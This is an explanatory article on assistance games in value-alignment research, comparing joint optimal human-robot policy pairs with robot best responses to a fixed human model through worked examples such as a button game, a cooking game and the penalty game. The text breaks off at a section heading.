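# Joint optimal policies and robot best responses to a fixed human policy in assistance games

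## The assistance game and its two solutions

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot who work toward a goal that only the human knows. It belongs to research on value alignment, the problem of making a machine act on what its user really wants. Both players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest, but the robot has to work out which outcomes are good from what the human does. The "robot" can be software. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used the model to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and they expect it to suit coding assistants too.

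A designer can solve an assistance game in two ways. The first treats the human and the robot as a team, assumes that both could follow any policy, and finds the best pair of policies. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, for everything the player may have observed. The second takes the human's existing behavior as given and finds the best policy for the robot alone.

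Both views go back to the field's early papers. In 2014, Fern and colleagues studied helpers that do not know their user's goal, and modeled the user as part of the environment that the helper has to predict. A user modeled this way has no incentive to go out of their way to inform the helper. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted the human to have that incentive, so in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they made the human a second decision-maker who shares in the planning.

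### The definition

The 2016 name, usually shortened to CIRL, comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that simply adopted the reward function it had inferred would run into trouble: after watching someone make for the kitchen every morning, it might want coffee for itself. In CIRL the robot has one objective from the start, to maximise the human's reward, and what it learns is what that reward is. The game has these parts:

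- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the transition distribution, which gives the odds of each next state for a given state and pair of actions;
- Θ, the set of possible values of a reward parameter θ, together with the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- P₀, the prior, a distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
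- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Both then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state. The human's policy may use θ and the whole history of states and actions, while the robot's may use only the history.

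The robot does not observe rewards. This matters because a robot that did could often work out θ from them and would hardly need to watch the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a version of the game in which the players meet over many rounds and the assistant sees the reward at the end of each.

Versions also differ in the order of moves. The 2016 definition includes turn-taking as a special case, in which a player's action has no effect during the other player's turn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) makes turn-taking part of the definition, so that at each step the human acts and the robot sees the action before it acts. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader version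 in which each player has only a partial view of the state, so the robot too may know things that the human does not.

### One score, two ways to maximise it

Write πᴴ for the human's policy and πᴿ for the robot's. The expected return of the pair is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the expectation runs over the draw from P₀, the transitions, and any randomness in the policies themselves. Since θ is one of the things J averages over, J scores a pair before anyone knows which goal the human will have. A pair can serve a rare goal badly and still come out on top.

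The joint solution maximises J over both arguments:

(πᴴ, πᴿ) ∈ argmax over all πᴴ and πᴿ of J(πᴴ, πᴿ).

Any pair that reaches this maximum is a joint optimal policy pair. For the other solution the designer first writes down a human model, that is, an assumed human policy π̂ᴴ, and then maximises over the robot's policy only:

πᴿ ∈ argmax over all πᴿ of J(π̂ᴴ, πᴿ).

A robot policy that achieves this is a best response to π̂ᴴ.

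One can find the joint optimum by computing the robot's best response to every possible human policy and keeping the pair that earns the most reward. A best response to an assumed human policy therefore never earns more than the joint optimum, and it earns as much only if that human policy belongs to some joint optimal pair. This is not enough reason to prefer the joint solution, because its value depends on both players following the optimal pair and the designer controls only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They warn that computing it is not the same as "solving" the game for a real robot, which meets people who have not coordinated with it in advance.

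Later authors use the word "solve" less carefully, so comparing their results requires checking what each means by it. For Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, solving an assistance game means finding the pair of policies that maximises J. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the word, but their algorithm searches for a best response to a human model they fixed beforehand.

### Equilibrium, and why it is not enough

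A pair of policies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can raise J by changing only its own policy. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls such a pair in a CIRL game a pedagogic equilibrium.

Every joint optimal pair is an equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching to another policy while the partner's policy stayed fixed, the new pair would have a higher J than the old one, because both players receive the same reward. The old pair would then not have been optimal.

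An equilibrium need not be an optimal joint policy, because equilibrium rules out only the improvements that one player can make alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a very small example. Two players share a payoff, and each chooses 0 or 1. If both choose 1 they receive K, if both choose 0 they receive nothing, and if they differ they lose P. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to 1 alone changes the payoff from 0 to −P. This equilibrium falls short of the optimum by K, which can be arbitrarily large.

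### The button game

A small assistance game shows all of these ideas. The human wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and θ is the drink they want. They press a red or blue button, with no penalty for either. The robot sees which button they pressed, but not θ, and brings tea or coffee. Both players get a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and the game ends.

Neither button means anything in itself. If the players do not randomise, the human has four policies (two codes, or the same button every time) and so does the robot, which makes sixteen pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the general count for one-round games of this type: with N possible values of θ, M human actions and K robot actions, there are Mᴺ · Kᴹ pairs. Ten drinks and ten buttons would already make 10²⁰. With two of each, it is possible to write out J for all of them:

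| Human's policy | Robot reads red as tea, blue as coffee | Robot reads red as coffee, blue as tea | Robot always brings tea | Robot always brings coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for tea, blue for coffee | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue for tea, red for coffee | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always blue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Randomising would not help. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that in one-round common-payoff games such as this one, where all players receive the same payoff from each outcome, every optimal pair is a mixture of optimal pairs that do not randomise. So the best value is 1, and two codes reach it. If the human uses one code and the robot the other, the robot brings the wrong drink every time and the pair earns 0. Both codes give the same J, so how two players come to share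 one is a separate problem.

Twelve policy pairs are worth 1/2, but only four of them are equilibria. In these four, the human presses the same button whatever they want, and the robot brings the same drink whichever button they press. The robot can't learn anything from the button, and the human has no reason to signal with it because it doesn't affect the drink. In the other eight pairs, one player could do better by changing policy. If the human signals which drink they want but the robot always brings the same one, the robot gains by responding to the signal. If the robot responds to the button but the human always presses the same one, the human gains by signaling.

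This bad equilibrium is milder than the one in Garrido-Merchán's example. A human who starts pressing red for tea while the robot ignores the buttons still earns 1/2, so the human loses nothing by trying it, and the robot can then gain by responding to the buttons. In the game with the penalty, whichever player changes strategy first incurs the penalty P.

Hadfield-Menell proves by example that assistance games can have inferior equilibria. A human demonstrates a route across a grid, and the robot must then choose between a map with lava and a map without. There are two equally likely values of θ, which differ only in whether lava has a positive reward or an equally large negative one. The demonstration grid has no lava, and several routes across it are equally good. If the human picks among the best routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and may as well guess. This is an equilibrium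 because neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. If instead one of the best routes stands for "lava is good" and another for "lava is bad", the robot always picks the right map. The human loses no reward by signalling this way, but the signal works only if both players give the routes the same meaning.

Now fix the human. Suppose the designer has watched people use the machine and found that they press red for tea and blue for coffee 80% of the time, and the other button otherwise. When the robot sees red, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the human wants tea as

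(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and blue points to coffee just as strongly. The best response is to take the buttons at their usual meaning, which earns 0.8. Ignoring them earns 0.5 and reading them backwards earns 0.2.

This pair is not an equilibrium, since the human could raise the value to 1 by pressing more carefully. The calculation excludes that option because the designer treats the 80% as a fact about people. The robot policy also appears in one of the two joint optimal pairs, so here the two solutions can produce the same robot. However, the designer picks the best response using a model of which code people use, whereas a solver that maximises J over both policies could just as well return the robot that reads red as coffee, which would earn 0.2 with these people.

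### A fixed human policy may still react

Here, "fixed" means that the solver takes the human's policy as given instead of choosing it. The human's actions can still depend on what the robot does, because a policy is a rule for responding to what has happened so far, including the robot's actions.

Suppose the button game runs for two rounds, with the same θ in both and no discounting. One human presses the expected button 80% of the time in each round, regardless of what the robot brought. The robot earns 0.8 in the first round and only 0.8 in the second, because a second press that agrees with the first confirms the choice it would have made anyway, and one that disagrees leaves both values of θ equally likely. The total is 1.6. Another human follows the same rule in the first round but uses the second press to show whether the first drink was right, pressing red if it was and blue if it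 wasn't. The robot remembers what it brought, so it now knows θ and earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Both human policies count as fixed because the designer could write down either rule in full before computing anything.

Some models let the human respond to the robot only through the state of the world. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, make the human's policy depend only on the current state and θ. Such a human can still respond when the robot puts a block in the wrong place, because the human can see the block and break it. They justify this simplification by citing the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy needs only these two inputs. That paper's result is weaker. It guarantees an optimal pair of policies that depends on the state and the robot's belief (its probability distribution over θ), and in general the human needs to take account of that belief too, just as people act differently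 when they can tell that someone has misunderstood them.

If the human model does depend on the history, the robot's task becomes harder. Hadfield-Menell points out that the robot then has to consider how its actions will change the human's later behaviour other than through the state of the world. The robot is still choosing a best response to a fixed human policy.

The assumption of a fixed human policy fails only when the human's whole policy depends on the robot's whole policy. This would happen if people read the robot's manual before play began and then chose their best response to it. Any change to the robot would then change the human policy too, so there would be no single π̂ᴴ. With a shared reward, the designer would pick the robot policy that earns most when the human best responds to it. This is the same as maximising J over both policies, so it gives the joint solution. Ananthakrishnan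 and colleagues state the result in game-theoretic terms. In a common-payoff game, the optimal equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium of either player, meaning the best outcome for that player if it commits to a policy first. In the button game, the manual could be a label on each button. If the designer prints "tea" on one and "coffee" on the other, and people follow the labels, either choice of colours earns 1.

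## How to compute a joint optimal policy pair

The button game has only sixteen policy pairs, so each can be scored individually. In a game that lasts several steps, a policy needs an action for every possible history, and there are too many pairs to list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) avoided listing them by turning the two-player game into a planning problem for one imaginary decision-maker. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the computation needed to solve that problem by an exponential factor.

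### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single agent sees the whole state before each action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden and the agent gets only clues about it. A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several players who share a reward but see different clues. Assistance games are a special case in which θ is the hidden part of the state.

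*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) compares how hard the three models are to solve over a limited number of steps. An algorithm can solve an MDP in polynomial time. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Dec-POMDPs with two or more players are NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, or roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

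The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can fill a square grid so that neighbours always match. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They lose a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. Neither player knows which square the other sees, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they agree on a complete tiling beforehand. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the game, so even writing down a good policy can take exponential time.

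In the tiling game, both players have private information. In an assistance game where both players see the state, the robot has no private information, and the human's only private information is θ, which never changes.

### The coordinator

The 2016 reduction uses a technique from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied teams of controllers who share some of their information. They imagined a coordinator who knows only the shared part. The coordinator can't choose the best action for a controller without knowing that controller's private information, so it gives each controller a rule that assigns an action to everything the controller might privately know.

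Their smallest example shows why this helps. Two controllers see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits a controller can see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the shared bit. Each problem has 2² × 2² = 16 pairs of rules for choosing an action from the private bit, so the coordinator evaluates 32 pairs instead of 256.

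In an assistance game, the shared information is the current state and everything the players have done so far. The robot knows nothing else, so the coordinator simply gives it an action. The human also knows θ, so the coordinator gives them a decision rule δ, which is a table with one action for each value of θ. Each step then goes like this:

1. The coordinator looks at the state s and at its belief b over θ, and picks a decision rule δ and a robot action aᴿ.
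2. The human looks up θ in the table and takes the action δ(θ), while the robot takes aᴿ.
3. The coordinator sees the human's action and the next state. It rules out every θ for which δ prescribes some other action, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The next state gives the robot no further information about θ, because the transition distribution T does not depend on θ. The robot learns about θ only by comparing the human's action with the table.

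In the button game, the coordinator chooses among four tables. If it picks "red for tea, blue for coffee", the robot can tell from the press which drink the human wants and brings it, for a reward of 1. If it picks "always red", the robot learns nothing from the press, and its expected reward is at most 1/2.

The coordinator exists only in the calculation, but Hadfield-Menell argues that its best strategy has the same value as the best policy pair in the original game. For any policy pair, the coordinator can earn the same value by filling in its table at each point with what the human's policy would do for each θ and giving the robot the action from the robot's policy. Conversely, the two players can carry out any coordinator strategy. Both have the coordinator's information, so each can work out its instructions and follow them without any messages passing between them.

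The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so a game with 100 world states and ten goals has |S| × |Θ| = 1,000 possible hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations so far, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with time. The same growth occurs in assistance games where the human and robot each have a partial view of the world. Emmons and colleagues point out that these games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard in general.

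### Why the robot's belief is enough

An agent in a POMDP can forget its history without loss as long as it remembers its belief, the probability it gives to each hidden state. The coordinator sees s, so its belief concerns only θ. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so the two have the same belief. It follows that some optimal pair has the form

πᴿ(s, b) and πᴴ(s, b, θ).

In statistical terms, the robot's belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

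The human's policy depends on the robot's belief b as well as the state s and θ, because two histories can lead to the same state but leave the robot with different beliefs. Suppose a human and a robot are cooking together under a plan in which the human waits first to signal "sandwich". The counter looks the same whether the human waited and then cut bread or cut bread and then waited, but the robot learns what to make only in the first case. A human who cut the bread first may still need to tell the robot what to make, and an optimal policy has to account for that.

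To follow such a policy, the human has to keep track of what the robot believes. In theory the human can do this without guessing, because all the robot's evidence is public and the human knows how the robot interprets it under the plan. Players in a general Dec-POMDP, by contrast, must form beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Deterministic decision rules also limit the number of beliefs to plan for. Under these rules, the robot can only rule out values of θ, so from a given start its belief is always the prior restricted to some subset of Θ. With ten goals, that leaves at most 1,023 beliefs.

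When the human's and robot's policies are chosen together, the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ. Nayyar and colleagues warn that if one player follows an arbitrary policy, the other's best response may need the full shared history. For example, if the human's behaviour depends on a mistake the robot made ten steps ago, a robot that remembers only its belief about θ may predict that behaviour badly.

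### The cost that remains

The reduction keeps the hidden state small, but the coordinator has a great many actions. A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each value of θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can combine each of them with any robot action, which gives

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

actions at every step. With four human actions, five robot actions and ten goals, that is 5,242,880.

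The comparison with POMDPs needs qualifying because the PSPACE result measures difficulty against the size of the POMDP, and here the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the larger action space may leave the reduced problem very hard.

### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues eliminated the decision rules by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant, both the state and θ. Their method modifies value iteration, a standard algorithm that works backwards from the last step of a game.

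Value iteration for POMDPs works with conditional plans. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a function v that maps each possible human action to the plan to follow next. (If chance affects the next state, v can also depend on that state.) The algorithm stores the plan's value for each state s and each θ as α_σ(s, θ). The plan's value in state s under belief b is then Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ).

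Suppose the robot follows σ and the human takes action aᴴ. The pair then earns

Q_σ(s, aᴴ, θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the value of the robot's continuation plan, which the algorithm has already computed because it works backwards.

If the designer had fixed a human model π̂ᴴ, the next step, known as the backup, would average over that model:

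α_σ(s, θ) = Σ π̂ᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) Q_σ(s, aᴴ, θ), summed over aᴴ.

The modified update puts a maximum in place of the average:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of Q_σ(s, aᴴ, θ).

The backup now computes the human's choice, so the solver no longer has to list decision rules and searches only over the robot's |Aᴿ| actions and their continuations. Malik and colleagues prove that this cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

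To see why this never removes an optimal human action, compare it with a coordinator that tries every decision rule against the same robot plan. For that coordinator,

max over δ of Σ b(θ) Q_σ(s, δ(θ), θ) = Σ b(θ) [ max over aᴴ of Q_σ(s, aᴴ, θ) ].

Each entry in the table δ gives the action for one value of θ and affects only that value's term in the sum. The solver can therefore find the best table by choosing the best action for each θ separately. With four actions and five goals, it evaluates 20 action-goal pairs instead of 4⁵ = 1,024 tables. The belief b only weights the terms, so it doesn't change which action is best for a given θ.

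Within a single robot plan σ, the entries don't affect each other, because σ fixes the robot's response to each action. What the robot can infer from an action does depend on who else would take it, and the method accounts for this by searching over robot plans. Under another plan, the robot responds differently, and the human's best actions may differ too. The solver compares the two plans by their totals.

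The separation would fail if the human could not see the whole state. They would then have to take the same action in states they couldn't tell apart, so a single choice of action would affect several terms of the sum.

Value iteration also safely discards robot plans that are not the best at any belief. Suppose the optimal solution continues with a discarded plan after some human action. Some remaining plan does at least as well at the robot's belief at that point, so the solver can substitute it, keeping the human's decision rule fixed, without lowering the value. Letting the human choose again cannot lower the value either.

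The number of robot plans still grows. If N plans remain from the next step, the current step has |Aᴿ| × N^|Aᴴ| candidates. With three actions for each player, there are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans before any discarding. With four actions each, there are about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. Adding actions increases the number of value tables, while adding goals only makes each table longer. Choosing the robot policy is hard even in one-round games, where Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint reward.

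The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes by replacing the maximum with any rule that turns the values Q_σ into action probabilities. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q_σ), and a larger β means fewer errors. The result is a robot policy for someone who understands the robot's plan but responds to it imperfectly.

The optimality proof covers only the version with the maximum, and discarding plans is riskier with a noisy human. Suppose β = 1 and a person chooses between an action worth 1 and a mistake worth −10. They almost never make the mistake, so the average value is very close to 1. If a better continuation plan raises the mistake's value to −1, they make it about 12% of the time and the average falls to 0.76. A plan that looks worse for every θ can therefore be the better one to keep, because it makes the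 mistake less likely.

### The cooking game

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game, which Hadfield-Menell also uses in his thesis. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot initially assigns them equal probability. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants.

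With four actions per player and two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions. (The thesis mistakenly gives 32, but its own formula yields 64.) The modified update leaves only the robot's four actions.

Suppose first that the human acts as if alone, choosing at random among the ingredients the dish needs. Someone who wants a sandwich starts with bread or meat, and someone who wants soup starts with any of the three. If the robot sees bread, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a sandwich as

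(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 0.6.

Meat gives the same result, and only tomatoes identify the dish. After one action, the robot's best guess is right two times out of three.

In the joint solution that Malik and colleagues describe, the robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. The human makes tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich, so after one round the robot knows which dish the human wants. In the second round, the players add one unit of bread and one more unit of tomato for soup, or each add bread for a sandwich.

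Waiting would slow down someone working alone, but it causes no delay here because two players can prepare four units in two rounds and a sandwich takes three. The human uses the spare turn as a signal. Preparing bread would signal the sandwich just as well. Hadfield-Menell's thesis introduces the game with that rule, which also finishes either dish in two rounds, so even this small game has more than one optimal plan.

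With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the joint solution always produced the right dish. When an expert acted as if alone, paired with a robot that had an accurate model of that behaviour, the pair failed up to 50% of the time. Each robot had planned for the kind of human it was paired with, so the gap measures what the pair gains when the human changes their behaviour too, not how much a better robot would help someone who still acts as if alone.

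For the time trials, Malik and colleagues used two ingredients, which gives each player three actions:

| Recipes | Coordinator actions | Standard value iteration | With the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 s |

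Adding a third recipe only triples the coordinator's actions, but it makes the standard method almost 90 times slower because the extra actions multiply the number of plans at every step. With the modified update, the same change adds 0.04 seconds. Adding ingredients slows both methods more than adding recipes does, as expected from the number of plans. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

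For larger games, the update can be built into two approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration computes values only at a sample of beliefs. Given an hour and five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. The other solver, POMCP, explores possible futures by random simulation. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.43 without the update and 0.63 with it, though results varied widely between runs. The largest game solved had about 10¹⁰ states. A game like Minecraft is far larger, and researchers train a neural network for it instead.

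### A plan agreed before the human sees θ

To reach the joint optimum, both players must follow a plan they agreed on before the human learned θ, because the coordinator's table must cover every goal the human might have. A human who signals "sandwich" by waiting relies on both players knowing that the human would have made tomatoes if they had wanted soup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest the solution could help train people to be better teachers.

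The assumption also affects what the solver returns. Under the plan with the opening wait, the human never begins with bread, so the robot's response to bread doesn't affect the expected reward. The robot's policy must still include a response, but the solver may return one that isn't sensible, and someone who doesn't know the plan might well begin with bread. Bayes' rule can't determine what the robot should believe in that case, because the plan gives the action a probability of zero.

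Malik and colleagues tested several simulated humans in a game with three ingredients and four recipes, and averaged the results over robots built with different assumptions about human error. When the human signalled as in the joint solution, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the human's choices were noisy. When the human acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time without noise and about 40% with it.

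They also ran a small pilot study in which twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with one robot that expected signals and one that expected an isolated expert. Each game had three ingredients, two rounds and between two and five recipes. The robot that expected signals did only slightly better over all the games (p = 0.08), but clearly better in games with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the robot that expected signals.

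The participants had some help in coordinating. The experimenters told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and they could see the robot's first move before making their own. Many still said they behaved much the same way with both. One described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

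## Several optimal pairs, and how two players settle on the same one

A solver that returns a joint optimal policy pair may have picked it from many equally good ones. The button game has two optimal codes. With N equally likely drinks and N buttons, there are N! codes, one for each way of matching buttons to drinks, so ten drinks give 3,628,800 codes, each worth 1. If the human and the robot each pick a code at random, the robot brings the right drink one time in ten on average, the same as if it ignored the buttons.

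In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that having several optimal pairs creates a coordination problem of the kind Craig Boutilier described in 1999. They leave it to future work.

The problem remains even though the players have the same reward. Neither wants to mislead the other, but both would be content with any optimal pair, so neither has grounds to prefer one. The human should press red for tea if the robot reads red as tea, and the robot should read it that way if the human presses red for tea. This reasoning is circular, so neither player can use it to work out what red means.

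### Planning when the players may fail to match

Coordination problems also make it hard to assign values to states, which was Boutilier's main concern in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999). Value iteration needs a value for every state, but when success in a state depends on two players making matching choices, the state's value depends on how likely they are to match.

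*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) illustrates this with a short game. One player first decides whether to opt out, which gives both players a safe payoff of 6, or to lead them into a second state. There each player chooses *a* or *b*, and they do well only if their choices match. Suppose each player receives 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. A planner that assumes the players will coordinate values the second state at 10 and always enters it, while one that assumes they will choose at random values it at 0 and always opts out.

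Neither planner is right if the players will meet again and can stick with whatever worked. Boutilier's remedy was to extend value iteration so that the state also records how far the players have got in coordinating. Take a very simple way of coordinating: the players choose at random until they match, and then repeat that choice for good. The planner then has to remember only whether they have matched yet. Let V(n) be the best expected total when n plays remain and they have not. Then

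V(n) = max { 6 + V(n−1), ½ · 10n + ½ · (−10 + V(n−1)) }.

The left-hand option is to opt out this time, and the right-hand option is to try for a match. Half the time the players succeed and earn 10 in every remaining play, and half the time they lose 10 and face the same decision with one play fewer. Starting from V(0) = 0, opting out is better with one, two or three plays left. With four left the options tie at 24, and with five left trying for a match is worth 32 and opting out is worth 30. So a pair that will work together for a while should risk some early failures, but a pair that will meet only once should opt out.

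The joint solvers for assistance games do not make this calculation, because they compute the value of every state as if the players already shared a plan. Suppose the robot in the button game can also bring a tray with both drinks, which is worth 0.7 because one of them goes to waste. The joint solution never uses the tray, since a shared code is worth 1. But suppose the robot thinks there is a probability p that the person uses the code it expects, and that the person otherwise uses the opposite one. Reading the buttons in the expected way then has an expected value of p, and the robot should bring the tray whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below 0.3, it should read the buttons the other way round. The joint solution doesn't determine p, which depends on what people actually do.

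### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, designed a game in which doubt about which optimum to play drives both players to a poor outcome. Two players share the payoff, and each has two good actions, A and B, and a safe one:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays safe | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 10 | 0 | k |
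| **Play safe** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play B** | k | 0 | 10 |

The number k is a penalty for choosing different good actions. All three matches are equilibria, and two of them are optimal.

If k is −100, either good action earns ½ · 10 + ½ · (−100) = −45 on average against a partner who is equally likely to play A or B, while the safe action earns 0. A player who is certain that the partner will play A or B should choose A only if the partner's chance of playing A is above 10/11, or about 91%. Two players who reason this way play safe and earn 2.

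Claus and Boutilier had pairs of learning programs play such games repeatedly. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and at first they chose actions more or less at random. Against a partner choosing uniformly at random, a good action averages −30 when k is −100, while the safe action averages about 0.67. Both programs therefore drift towards the safe action, and once one plays it regularly, the other's best response is to play it too. With a penalty this large, the programs were almost certain to converge to the safe pair. With smaller penalties, more pairs of programs reached an optimum.

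Some of these programs kept a separate estimate for each combination of the two players' actions, so they had learned that a match on A gives a reward of 10. They still got stuck because they chose by averaging over their partner's past actions. In a simpler game with two equally good matches and no penalty, the programs coordinated quickly and reached each match in about half of the trials. The choice between the two matches was down to chance, and this matters when a trained policy has to work with a partner from outside its training run.

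One way to avoid the safe equilibrium is for each program to be optimistic, rating each action by what it would earn if the partner made the best matching choice. Optimism alone did badly in the penalty game, because A and B got the same rating and the two programs kept choosing mismatched actions. In preliminary trials, Claus and Boutilier weighted the optimistic value by how likely the partner seemed to match, and the programs found an optimum every time.

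Chalkiadakis and Boutilier later objected that optimistic methods steer players toward the best equilibrium however large the penalties along the way. If later rewards count for less, those penalties may outweigh the gain. In their method, a program values an action partly for what it reveals about the partner and how it will change the partner's later choices. The objection is stronger when the partner is a person, who experiences every mismatch while the robot explores.

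### What payoffs alone can settle

Game theorists have looked for principles that rational players could use to work out which equilibrium to expect. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, and two of its principles are now standard.

Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for every player than the other equilibria. In an assistance game, it amounts to joint optimality. It rules out the equilibrium in which the human always presses red and the robot ignores the buttons, but it does not distinguish between the two codes. Crawford (1991) points out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that a player has reason to act on payoff dominance only if they believe it is obvious enough for the others to act on it too.

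Risk dominance accounts for doubt about the partner. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. The standard example is the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting hare earns the same whatever the other hunter does, and if a stag is not worth much more than a hare, hunting hare is risk-dominant even though both hunters would do better with the stag.

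That conflict cannot arise when two players with two actions each share every payoff. If the better match is worth H, the worse match L, and a mismatch m, then against a partner who flips a coin, the better action earns (H + m)/2 and the worse one earns (L + m)/2, so the better action always earns more. In Garrido-Merchán's game, where both players lose P on a mismatch, risk dominance therefore selects the good equilibrium however large P is. Hunting hare is safe in the stag hunt because a mismatch hurts only the other hunter, whereas in a common-payoff game it hurts both players equally.

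With three actions, the safe one can win, as it does in the penalty game, but only because there are two optima and players can't tell whether to play A or B. If A and the safe action were the only choices, A would earn 5 and the safe action 1 against a partner who picked between them by coin flip. The same is true of B.

No rule based only on payoffs can remove that doubt. Swapping the names A and B for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, so such a rule must give A and B the same probability. If both players follow rules of this kind and choose independently, their expected payoff is at most the larger of 2 and (10 + k)/2, so they can't count on 10. Similarly, swapping red and blue in the button game changes no payoff, so a human who follows such a rule presses each button half the time for either drink, and the pair earns 1/2 on average.

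According to Crawford, when a game is perfectly symmetric and the players have no shared names for their actions, Harsanyi and Selten first work out what the players can expect given the resulting uncertainty, before comparing payoffs. By this reasoning, the safe pair is the better choice in the penalty game once k falls below −6.

Some ties between optimal pairs are not symmetries, and those are easier to break. In the cooking game, waiting and preparing bread signal a sandwich equally well, but they are not interchangeable, because bread goes into the sandwich. A person who knows neither plan has no reason to start by waiting, so a designer can prefer the bread plan even though both have the same J.

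### Labels, precedents and plans for a team

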